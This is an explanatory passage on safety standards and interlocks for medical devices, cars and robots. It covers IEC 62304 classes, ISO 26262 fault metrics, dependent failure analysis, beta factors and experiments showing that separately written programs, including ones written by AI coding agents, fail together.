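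IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical software. It doesn't assign failure rates. It sorts software into three classes by the harm it could still cause after controls outside the software have done their work, and the class determines how much the manufacturer must document. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, summarises the main differences:

| Class | Remaining harm | Main documents |
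|---|---|---|
| A | None, or an acceptable risk | Requirements, system tests and release |
| B | Injury, but not serious | Also the architecture and the verification of the parts |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also the detailed design |

Software counts as Class C until the manufacturer classifies it. When classifying software, the manufacturer must assume that it will fail, so careful programmers or a lack of failures so far can't justify a lower class.

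A manufacturer can argue for a lower software safety class by pointing to a limit that the software can't override. The Johner Institute's examples include a mechanism shaped so it can't trap a finger, a motor that physically can't exceed a certain speed, and a second software system, on its own hardware, that checks the first and intervenes. Class C software that sets an accelerator's beam, for example, may move to Class B if an independent circuit stops the beam after one excessive pulse and the manufacturer can show that the remaining harm would not be serious. The manufacturer must verify that the circuit is in place and works.

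A monitor inside the same software system may reduce the risk, but it can't lower that system's safety class. ISO 26262 is looser for carmakers, letting them split a requirement between two programs on one chip if they can prove the programs are independent.

The weakest item on the Johner Institute's list is also the one that relies on a user to check the values before treatment. The Therac-25's operators were watching the console, but its readings were wrong and its warnings were too frequent to take seriously. The institute notes that a manufacturer relying on such a check will usually have to test whether users perform it.

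Lowering the software's class may save less than manufacturers hope. The Johner Institute, which sells advice on compliance, recommends developing all software to Class C because the steps that a lower class omits are part of competent programming. It calls the standard the minimum for professional work. The outside limit is more useful because it still protects the patient when the software is wrong, whatever its class.

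### Keeping software items apart

IEC 62304 allows parts of a software system to have different classes if the manufacturer can justify keeping them separate (*segregation*). The system as a whole still takes the highest class among its parts. For Class C software, the manufacturer must identify any segregation needed to control a risk and state how it will ensure that the segregation works. The standard doesn't prescribe a method or require a separate processor.

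In its article on segregation, the Johner Institute says separate processors and memory are usually sufficient. On a shared processor, whether the segregation is sufficient depends on which failure it is meant to stop. In one of the institute's examples, one component calculates a radiation dose and a second reviews the value before accepting it. The second can catch an error in the calculation. But if the first can send data that overflows the second's memory and crashes it, the segregation is insufficient, because the crash removes the check that protects the patient.

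This is much the same problem as freedom from interference in cars. Manufacturers often draw the components as separate boxes without explaining why a fault can't spread between them, or never test what happens when a neighbouring component crashes or sends bad data.

The current text of IEC 62304 is the 2006 edition with an amendment from IEC (2015) that made the classification depend on risk. In July 2026, the Johner Institute reported that the working group for the second edition had dealt with nearly 1,500 comments and was preparing another committee draft, and that publication might not come until 2029. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a proposal to replace the three classes with two levels, the lower for today's Class A and the higher for Classes B and C.

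### Design measures before warnings

Both standards work alongside ISO 14971, which sets out how a manufacturer manages risk across the whole device. For reducing a risk, it gives much the same order of priority as IEC 61508:

1. Make the design and manufacture inherently safe.
2. Add protective measures to the device or the manufacturing process.
3. Give users safety information and, where appropriate, training.

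BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains that the first risk-control option removes the hazardous situation, for example by making a single-use device physically impossible to reuse. An interlock belongs to the second option because it blocks a dangerous beam or dose that is still possible.

AECL's early responses were mostly of the third kind, instructions to users. After the Hamilton accident and again after the last one at Yakima, it told users to look at the turntable before treating anyone. After Tyler, it asked hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape the switch contacts open so that operators couldn't use the key to edit prescriptions. The FDA objected that AECL's letter didn't describe the defect or its dangers. A manufacturer following ISO 14971 today would have to consider design changes and protective measures before relying on instructions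 like these.

The ranking doesn't require a manufacturer to choose hardware. Well-designed software can count as a protective measure, and the manufacturer judges which measures are practicable and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO published the current edition, the third, in 2019 and reviewed and confirmed it in 2025 (ISO, 2019).

### Two dose channels in an accelerator

More than a hundred kinds of device have their own requirements, and some of these requirements are much more specific about separation. IEC 60601-2-1, which covers medical electron accelerators, requires two dose-monitoring systems. In the usual arrangement, the primary system stops the beam when it has counted the prescribed number of units. If it fails, the secondary system stops the beam a small margin later. A fault in one system must not disturb the other, and if a part they share fails in a way that could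 affect both, the beam has to stop. A timer is a further backup.

Two channels of the same design could still saturate in the same beam, as the chambers at Tyler did. The standard therefore also requires a separate monitoring circuit on any machine that could exceed ten times its specified dose rate because of a fault. The circuit must keep the excess dose below 4 grays (400 rads), which is twice a typical daily treatment but a small fraction of what the Tyler patients received.

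The radiotherapy rule limits the outcome and also specifies some of the structure that must enforce that limit. It comes closer to a mandatory independent interlock than anything in ISO 26262. Such a rule is possible because a medical accelerator has one obvious dangerous output, which a sensor can measure directly, and because turning off the beam is safe.

### Pump limits and dosing algorithms

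An infusion pump's output is also easy to measure, but the dangerous amount depends on the drug and the patient. The particular standard for these pumps, IEC 60601-2-24, requires protection against overinfusion. It also requires the manufacturer to state the largest volume the pump could deliver by mistake under a single-fault condition, so that a hospital can judge whether the pump is suitable for a potent drug.

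Some insulin pumps receive commands from a separate algorithm, which reads a glucose sensor and recalculates the dose every few minutes. In 2019 the FDA created one device category for these pumps and another for the algorithms, so that different companies can make them. The rules require the pump to keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. It must also maintain safe treatment if the connection drops, for instance by returning to a rate the user programmed in advance.

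Suppose a pump has a maximum rate of 3 units of insulin an hour, and a faulty algorithm commands 30. If the pump's own software enforces the limit, it rejects the command or delivers no more than 3. This works however the algorithm calculated the rate, and updating the algorithm doesn't change the limit. The manufacturer has to choose and justify the limits, since the FDA's rules for this category don't set any numbers. The user or a clinician often adjusts the limits.

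The protection is incomplete because the fixed limit doesn't change with the patient's condition. Three units an hour may be reasonable after a large meal and dangerous for someone whose blood sugar is already falling. A limit low enough to be safe at the worst moment would make the pump useless for much of the day. The fixed limit protects against gross errors, while protection against moderate ones depends on the algorithm and the glucose sensor. IEC 60601-1-10, a separate standard in the 60601 family, applies to controllers that adjust treatment according to measurements of the patient, and it covers the fallback mode that such a system enters when something fails.

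### Surgical robots

The standard for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77, was published in 2019 and amended in 2023. It calls them "robotically assisted surgical equipment" and adds to the general requirements of IEC 60601-1, so the single-fault rule also applies to the motion of the arms. IEC 60601-1 requires end stops, or another means of stopping, to keep moving parts within their range, and these must be strong enough to hold when a fault is present.

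The manufacturer also has to work out which aspects of the robot's motion are essential performance and how to maintain them. Force limits like those for factory robots would make little sense, since a surgical instrument is supposed to cut tissue, and a force that is right for one tissue would tear another. Stopping the robot is also a less reliable remedy when an instrument is inside a patient.

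Makers have nevertheless found conditions that a simple interlock can check. On the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, the instruments follow the surgeon's hands only while a sensor detects a head at the viewer, so an accidental push on the hand controls has no effect when nobody is looking. The first da Vinci models also had two kinds of position sensor on the instrument arms' joints, so the system could compare their readings and detect when one was wrong. These design choices help a manufacturer meet the single-fault rule, but another robot could meet it differently. Neither protects against a surgeon, or software acting for one, moving the instrument smoothly to the wrong place.

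### Leveson's criticism, thirty years later

In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) reviewed how much had changed and found the progress disappointing. Software was still often replacing hardware backups and interlocks in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants, and where the hardware remained, software often controlled it. She also argued that nearly all standards for safety-critical software focus on whether programmers implemented the requirements correctly, although most accidents involving software come from wrong or missing requirements. In her view, the FDA responded impressively once it understood the Therac-25 accidents, but its later follow-through was weak, and for accelerators it emphasized reporting accidents more than preventing them.

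Leveson has investigated software accidents for decades, so her judgement is worth taking seriously, but the article gives no figure for how many devices lost their hardware interlocks. The Therac-25 is also an odd example for her point about requirements, because she and Turner noted in 1993 that it was unusual in involving coding errors.

Regulation had changed a good deal by the time Leveson wrote. When the first Therac-25 patients were hurt, US hospitals did not have to report accidents to the manufacturer or the FDA. Congress changed that in 1990. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) explains that since June 1997 most new device software has had to go through design controls, which include validation. Manufacturers must therefore establish that the device meets users' needs, as well as that the program matches its specification. Leveson knew of these changes and still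 considered the result inadequate.

Since 2017, the FDA has issued rules for connected insulin pumps that specify how a pump must behave when its controller fails. These rules apply to the device rather than to how programmers write its code. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) describes the software documents a manufacturer should submit for premarket review. In February 2026, the agency replaced most of its quality-system text with the international standard ISO 13485, which also includes design controls.

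Her complaint fits IEC 62304 fairly well. The standard does not cover validation and final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software. The Johner Institute calls the standard's chapter on software requirements problematic and reports that some large companies write two versions of the requirements document, one for auditors and one for developers. The complaint fits ISO 14971 less well, because that standard starts from the hazards of the whole device. The accelerator standard even specifies what must happen when the dose is wrong.

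None of these general standards forbids a manufacturer from replacing a hardware interlock with software, but the manufacturer must then show that the device is still safe with one fault present, and must usually develop the software to Class C. The next edition of IEC 62304 may make the software development requirement more explicit. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), IEC's design specification for the revision proposes putting any software that implements a risk control in the higher of the two levels.

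## Who checks that an interlock is independent, and how?

The manufacturer usually checks that an interlock is independent, and someone else then reviews the manufacturer's evidence. In the car industry, that reviewer may work for the same company.

In another version of the electric steering lock, a small second processor, the monitor, adds an extra speed check. The main processor runs the locking software, which has its own speed check, and commands the motor. The monitor has its own wheel-speed sensor and keeps a transistor in the motor's power supply switched off whenever the car is moving faster than 5 km/h, so a false lock command at 80 km/h has no effect. The manufacturer has split the ASIL D requirement into QM(D) for the main software and ASIL D(D) for the monitor, so it must show that no single cause can both produce the false command and disable the monitor.

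### Searching for shared causes

In *dependent failure analysis*, engineers take parts that must not fail together and look for anything that could affect both. Chonnad, Iacob and Litovtchenko, in *Dependent Failure Analysis For Safety-Critical IP And SoCs*, recommend searching in two directions. Engineers work down from the accident by asking which single events could lock the steering column at speed. They also work up from the circuit diagram by tracing what happens when each shared wire, supply or clock fails. The downward search can begin while the design is still a sketch and easy to change. The upward search needs a detailed design, but it can find connections that the sketch left out.

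ISO 26262 sorts the possible causes into seven groups, and engineers usually work from a longer checklist. *DFA failure initiators*, from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source software project for cars, lists shared libraries, configuration data, memory and processor time. For designs that rely on two different programs, it adds the same programming tools, staff and "social-cultural context". For example, two engineers with the same training can easily misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way.

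For the steering lock, the search might produce this:

| What both sides share | How it could defeat the interlock | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Low voltage makes both processors misbehave | A voltage detector that turns off the motor's supply |
| Circuit board | Water bridges the motor command and the monitor's output | Route the two lines far apart |
| Code library | The same faulty routine converts wheel pulses to km/h | Write the monitor's routine separately |
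| Requirements document | Both programs use the wrong threshold | Review by someone outside the project |

A complete loss of power isn't on the list, because the motor can't turn without it.

Chonnad and colleagues want a test for each remedy and a statement of the risk that remains. ISO 26262 sets no numerical limit on the remaining dependence. IEC 61508 has a scored questionnaire that feeds into an estimate of common-cause failures, but for a car the engineers have to argue in words that the remaining dependence is acceptable. The result depends a good deal on how well they imagined what could go wrong.

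### Counting hardware faults

The next piece of evidence is a *failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis*, in which engineers list every component, how often it fails, the ways it can fail, and its diagnostic coverage, which is the share of those failures that built-in checks detect or control. They give failure rates in FIT, or failures per billion hours. For example, if the monitor's transistor fails short, the interlock stops working and nobody notices, whereas if it fails open, the steering column won't lock and the driver complains.

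ISO 26262 summarises the analysis in three figures. The *single-point fault metric* falls when more faults can violate the safety goal by themselves, either because no safety mechanism covers them or because the mechanism misses them:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of such faults ÷ total failure rate).

The *latent fault metric* concerns faults that do no harm until another one occurs, and that neither the car nor the driver notices in the meantime:

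latent fault metric = 1 − (rate of latent faults ÷ rate of all faults that cannot violate the goal alone).

The third figure is the expected rate of dangerous failures per hour, averaged over the car's operating life.

| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
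| Dangerous failures per hour | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁸ |

According to In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, the failure-rate targets are required at ASIL C and D but only recommended at ASIL B, and ASIL A has none. The ASIL D limit is 10 FIT, or 10 failures per billion hours. A million cars, each driven an hour a day, would reach that limit with three or four dangerous failures a year across the fleet.

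Suppose, for illustration, that the lock's safety-related hardware has a total failure rate of 500 FIT. Of these, 300 are harmless. Another 100 could wrongly start the motor. The monitor blocks 98 of them and turns on a warning light, but 2 bypass it, for example through a short circuit beyond the transistor. The last 100 disable the monitor without any other effect, and a test at start-up finds 90 of them.

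The single-point fault metric is then 1 − 2/500, or 99.6%. The latent fault metric is 1 − 10/498, or 98%. The dangerous failure rate is about 2 FIT, because two independent faults coincide so rarely that they add almost nothing. The design meets all three ASIL D targets. Without the start-up test, all 100 faults in the monitor would be latent, and the latent fault metric would drop to 79.9%, below even the ASIL C target.

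If the monitor's programmer typed a threshold of 50 km/h instead of 5, the column could lock at 40 km/h. Every number in this calculation would stay the same, because the three figures count only random hardware failures and a wrong threshold is a systematic failure.

### Breaking the interlock on purpose

The coverage figures are estimates until somebody tests them. Engineers can do this through *fault injection*, deliberately causing faults and watching what happens, much as the plaintiffs' experts did when they stopped tasks in Toyota's engine computer.

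For the steering lock, testers might disconnect the speed sensor, lower the supply voltage gradually, or change the stored threshold. In each case they check that the motor stays off and measure how long the reaction takes. They might also freeze the monitor's clock. If the clock freezes while the car is parked, the transistor may be on and could stay on after the car drives away. One remedy is a circuit that keeps the transistor on only while the monitor sends it a constantly alternating signal.

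Engineers can't easily reach the wires inside a chip, so they simulate faults in them before the chip is made. A fault-injection campaign typically takes hundreds of thousands of simulations, according to *RESCUE* (2019), an overview of a research project on chip reliability. Many would be wasted, because a flipped bit often doesn't affect the result. *Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* (2020) describes a way to find the critical bits in advance and inject faults only into those. It notes that ISO 26262 "highly recommends" fault injection when developing integrated circuits.

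The results can invalidate the earlier calculation. If the start-up test found only 50%, rather than 90%, of the faults that disable the monitor, the lock's latent fault metric would fall to just under 90% and the design would miss its ASIL D target.

The start-up test has to check both the transistor and the current sensor. While the car is stationary, the monitor switches the transistor off, and the main processor sends the motor a pulse too short to move the bolt. The current sensor should read zero. But a dead sensor also reads zero, so the controller has to repeat the pulse with the transistor on and check that current flows. A simpler test that only reads back the monitor's output pin would miss a shorted transistor.

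### What the standard asks of software

Since nobody can give the monitor's software a failure rate, ISO 26262 grades the methods used to develop and test it. For each ASIL, its tables mark each method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which uses the standard's first edition, gives error handling as an example. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended mechanism was graceful degradation, in which the system keeps working at a reduced level. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy was also highly recommended. A developer may omit or replace a listed method but has to explain why.

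Some methods measure how much of the program the tests have exercised. Suppose the monitor blocks the motor if the speed is above 5 km/h *or* the speed signal is invalid.

- *Statement coverage* requires the tests to run every line. The standard highly recommends it at ASIL A and B.
- *Branch coverage* requires both outcomes of each decision, and is highly recommended from ASIL B to D. Two tests are enough here, a parked car and a fast one, both with valid signals.
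- *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), highly recommended at ASIL D, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. It needs a third test, a slow car with an invalid signal.

If the programmer got the validity check wrong, the two branch tests could both pass, but the third would fail. However, a program with a threshold of 50 km/h can still reach 100% on every measure if the program and its tests were written from the same wrong requirement.

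Developers also follow coding rules. For C, the usual set is MISRA C, which forbids or restricts constructions that often lead to mistakes. A program can fully check compliance with some of the rules, but others depend on values that exist only while the software runs. Programmers may depart from many of the rules if they document the reason.

Developers also check their tools, because a compiler can turn correct code into a faulty program and a test tool can miss a fault. They rate whether an error in the tool could introduce or hide a fault, and how likely they would be to notice. These ratings give a *tool confidence level* from 1 to 3. Level 1 needs no further work, but at levels 2 and 3 the manufacturer has to qualify the tool, for example by running it on cases with known answers. *RESCUE* describes a way to check the tools that analyse chip faults, by comparing their classifications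 with results from formal methods, fault injection and automatic test generators.

### The safety case and its judges

The *safety case* combines all of this into an argument that the product is acceptably safe. Its main claim here is that the column cannot lock while the car is moving. That claim is supported by others, such as that the monitor blocks every false command and that nothing disables both processors. Each supporting claim rests on evidence, such as a test report or the dependent failure analysis.

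A safety case can go out of date when the design changes. *ACCESS* (2024) describes software that links a safety case's claims to the underlying files. In its case study, the program reads the failure-mode spreadsheet and automatically checks whether the single-point fault metric still meets the 90% target.

Much of the evidence comes from suppliers. The monitor's chip may be a *safety element out of context*, a general-purpose product developed without knowledge of its specific use. The supplier states what the chip can do and what the supplier assumes about the rest of the design, such as that an external circuit monitors the supply voltage. If the interlock's designers leave out that circuit, the chip's ASIL D rating no longer supports their argument. ZVEI warns that users easily overlook the work these assumptions create.

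Several people then judge the result. Reviewers, typically from the project itself, check individual documents. Auditors, often from the quality department, check whether the company followed its processes. An assessor finally judges whether the product achieves functional safety, relying largely on what the reviewers and auditors found. ISO 26262 grades how independent these people must be:

| Grade | Who may do the checking |
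|---|---|
| I0 | The check is only recommended, but whoever does it must not be the author |
| I1 | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

The functional safety assessment needs independence level I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. ASIL A has no such requirement. The steering lock's assessor must therefore meet I3, which a colleague from a separate department can do. Outside certification is optional, though many suppliers buy it. ZVEI reports that no qualification scheme exists for assessors and that carmakers don't expect assessment companies to be accredited, so the industry relies on experience and reputation. The carmaker, which is responsible for the finished car, is also likely to examine a supplier's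 evidence closely.

Outside certificates are more common for robots and their components. Bodies such as TÜV and UL examine the design, witness tests and certify, for example, that a laser scanner meets its SIL or PL. The certificate doesn't cover whether the scanner was installed in the right place. EU law also treats some of these components more strictly than the robot itself. Under the current Machinery Directive, the maker of a scanner or a safety controller must involve an outside body unless it has fully applied suitable harmonised standards. This rule doesn't cover ordinary industrial robots, so the manufacturer can declare the robot's conformity itself, and the integrator can do the same for the finished cell.

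### What the law requires

The law behind all this differs considerably between sectors.

| Product and market | Check before sale | Status of the functional-safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, United States | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | Voluntary |
| Cars, EU | An authority approves each vehicle type | Not a condition of approval |
| Industrial robots, EU | Usually the manufacturer's own declaration | Voluntary, but gives a presumption of conformity |
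| Medical devices, United States | The FDA reviews most moderate- and high-risk devices | Voluntary, though the FDA recognises several standards |

An American carmaker certifies that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, none of which requires ISO 26262. The regulator, NHTSA, can test cars after they go on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. A carmaker could therefore legally sell a car whose steering lock has no safety case, but it would have little evidence to defend the design if the lock engaged on the motorway.

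Under *type approval*, used in the EU and many other countries, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone sells it. For steering and braking systems, the United Nations rules behind these approvals require the manufacturer to explain its safety concept to the testing organisation, which can check the car's behaviour with simulated faults. These requirements are close to those of ISO 26262, but they don't make that standard compulsory.

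The FDA also makes its decision before a device goes on sale. For a moderate-risk device such as a typical infusion pump, the manufacturer usually has to show that the product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The highest-risk devices need to go through a fuller approval process. FDA staff mostly review the manufacturer's documents and test results rather than testing the device themselves. For infusion pumps, the agency recommends that the submission include a safety case.

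### The new Machinery Regulation

The law for robots in Europe will change on 20 January 2027, when Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive. IBF Solutions records that the EU corrected this date from 14 January. There is no transition period, so a machine must comply with the Directive if it is placed on the market before 20 January and with the Regulation from that day on.

Like the Directive, the Regulation requires that faults in a control system not lead to hazardous situations, and it doesn't prescribe a separate protective circuit. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that manufacturers can still assess lower-risk machinery themselves. They must send a short list of products to an outside body for assessment, whatever standards they follow. The list includes safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. The Regulation also adds cybersecurity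 requirements, which the machine-tool association CECIMO asked to delay in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026).

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 kept the January date but changed the rules for AI in machines. Until then, a machine with an AI safety component had to meet technical requirements from both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. According to the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the European Commission must now add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

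Trade unionists object to the wait. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record that would show why. They argue that manufacturers can follow voluntary standards in the meantime, but that these can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, replies in effect in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Regulation's general safety requirements still apply to such a forklift. That seems right, but general requirements give an inspector less to work with than a specific duty to keep records.

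### Does certification reward paperwork?

A company can produce every document described above and still sell a dangerous machine. The assessor often works for the manufacturer or is paid by it, and mostly sees what the developers chose to write down. Some medical-device makers, for example, write a separate requirements document for auditors.

In the worst known example, a British military patrol aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They left many hazards unresolved and missed the serious fire risk.

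Testing the finished product can't replace this evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the steering lock fails dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, a manufacturer would need about 300 million hours of driving without a single such failure. That is 34,000 cars running day and night for a year, and a software update would cast doubt on the result. So somebody has to examine the design and the development process before sale, which is possible only if the developers documented both. For example, anyone doing a dependent failure analysis of Toyota's monitor chip would have had to identify which inputs the chip used, and would probably have noticed the missing check on the throttle command.

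This reply is a better argument for the work than for the certificate. An interlock can fail fault injection and start-up tests, and the engineers then have to change something. A form stating that a review took place has much less value. An assessor could reasonably ask which tests the steering lock failed and what the engineers changed, and should be suspicious if it failed none. ZVEI itself treats full compliance with ISO 26262 as the minimum for functional safety, but not generally as enough to make a product safe.

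## How much safety does a second channel add?

Suppose either of two channels can stop a dangerous movement, and each fails on one in a thousand *demands* (occasions when it has to act). If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in a million. Designers can seldom claim that figure, because real channels share some causes of failure, and even a small proportion of failures with a shared cause makes both channels much more likely to fail together.

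### The beta factor

Suppose each of two channels fails on one in a thousand demands, and 2 per cent of those failures come from a cause that also disables the other channel, such as a voltage surge. These shared causes defeat both channels on 20 demands in a million. The remaining failures coincide by chance on about one demand in a million. Both channels therefore fail together on about 21 demands in a million, about twenty times the rate for independent channels.

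The share of failures with a common cause is the *beta factor* (β) of IEC 61508. If each channel fails with probability p, then

probability that both fail ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p².

With p at one in a thousand, the formula gives:

| β | Both channels fail, per million demands | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.5% | 6 | 167 times |
| 2% | 21 | 48 times |
| 10% | 101 | 10 times |

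However good the channels are, adding the second can reduce failures by at most a factor of 1/β. When β is 2 per cent, that limit is 50, which can still be a large improvement. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a set of slides from the 61508 Association, lists SIL 4 as 10 to 100 failures per million demands. The pair with a β of 2 per cent is in that range, but to qualify it would also have to meet the standard's requirements on systematic failures.

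Double failures are too rare for most companies to measure β directly, so engineers usually estimate it with a scored checklist. The method in IEC 61508 gives values from 0.5 to 10 per cent for a pair of channels. O'Reilly's *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* describes a related method with two columns of scores. In the first column, channels on separate circuit boards score up to 85 points, and channels in separate rooms or buildings up to 95. Pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical one scores up to 100, but pairing a processor with hard-wired electronics scores only 70.

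The estimate of β depends heavily on judgement, and the joint failure rate is almost proportional to β. Because β is a share of the failure rate, the formula also implies that better parts make shared causes rarer, but a more durable relay does not prevent voltage surges. The method covers only hardware-related common causes, according to Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010*, a summary of that part of the standard. A β of 2 per cent therefore doesn't account for a software mistake that two programmers both make.

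### Programs written separately

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed *N-version programming* as a defence against software mistakes. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. The method's most optimistic reliability estimates depended on the assumption that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

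Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

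Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. From the individual failure rates, Knight and Leveson calculated the probability that two or more programs would fail on the same input if failures were independent:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails).

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

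Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than on the specification.

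Programs can fail together without influencing each other, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000. Both fail on one in 10,000 (1 per cent × 1/10 × 1/10), a hundred times more often than the one in a million obtained by multiplying their failure rates.

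### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students disputed the experiment's results, which they blamed on its "casual programming process", inadequate testing and a task too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which they had found very few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics had counted identical faults in the code but had not reported a test of whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since run such a test on 20 other programs and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. On that narrow question, Knight and Leveson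 clearly had the better argument. The size of the effect in industry is less certain, because all these experiments used students and small programs. Almost two decades after the original experiment, Cai, Vouk and Lyu, who was one of the original critics, still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, combining different versions of a program reduced failures. Individual programs failed on an average of 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three that decided by majority failed on about 40, roughly 17 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one input in a million.

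AI has made extra versions easier to produce, but they still tend to fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points. Majority voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

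*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models, most of them small or older, on 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement they would have brought if the programs had failed independently, and only 24 per cent when the same model wrote all five. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

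### A channel simple enough to be perfect

An interlock is usually much simpler than the controller it guards. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that this simplicity can justify multiplying two probabilities, which isn't justified for two complex programs. The idea came from work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software, which nobody could plausibly claim to be free of mistakes, so the target was at most one failure per thousand demands. A second, hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor, and it is simple enough that it may contain no design mistakes.

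Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B *perfect* if no design mistake will ever make it fail, however long it runs. They leave out worn parts, which engineers can analyse separately. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires both that A fails and that B is imperfect.
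2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect, and this stays the same from one demand to the next. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two events are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied:

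P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The third step would be wrong for two ordinary programs, because if one fails, the demand is probably a hard one, and the other is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether B has any flaw at all, instead of whether it fails on this demand. As a result, they can't give any credit to an imperfect B that works most of the time.

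The proof treats p_A and p_B as known, but assessors only have estimates, and both estimates can be wrong for the same reason. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood a requirement, the designers of B may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that something defeats both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

P_A and P_B are now the assessors' estimates assuming no such shared problem. If P_A is one in 1,000, P_B is one in 100 and C is one in 100,000, the bound is about two in 100,000. If P_A and P_B both improve to one in 10,000, their product falls to one in 100 million, but the bound is still about one in 100,000 because of C. British assessors often reject any claim below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, whatever the calculation gives.

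A shared assumption can defeat a working monitor, as happened on an Airbus A340 in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them was still classed as working, even though its commands weren't reaching the pumps.

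Littlewood and Rushby also apply their method to a monitor that watches a continuously running controller, which is closer to the situation in a car or robot. Suppose the controller exceeds its limit once in 10,000 hours, and there is a one in a thousand chance that the monitor is imperfect. Unprotected failures then occur at most once in ten million hours, plus any failures caused by shared parts such as a speed sensor.

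This figure is an average over two possibilities. Most likely the monitor is perfect and these failures never happen. But if it is imperfect, every machine of that model has the same flaw, and in the worst case each one fails about once in 10,000 hours. A manufacturer with a large fleet should give the second possibility more weight than it gets in the average.

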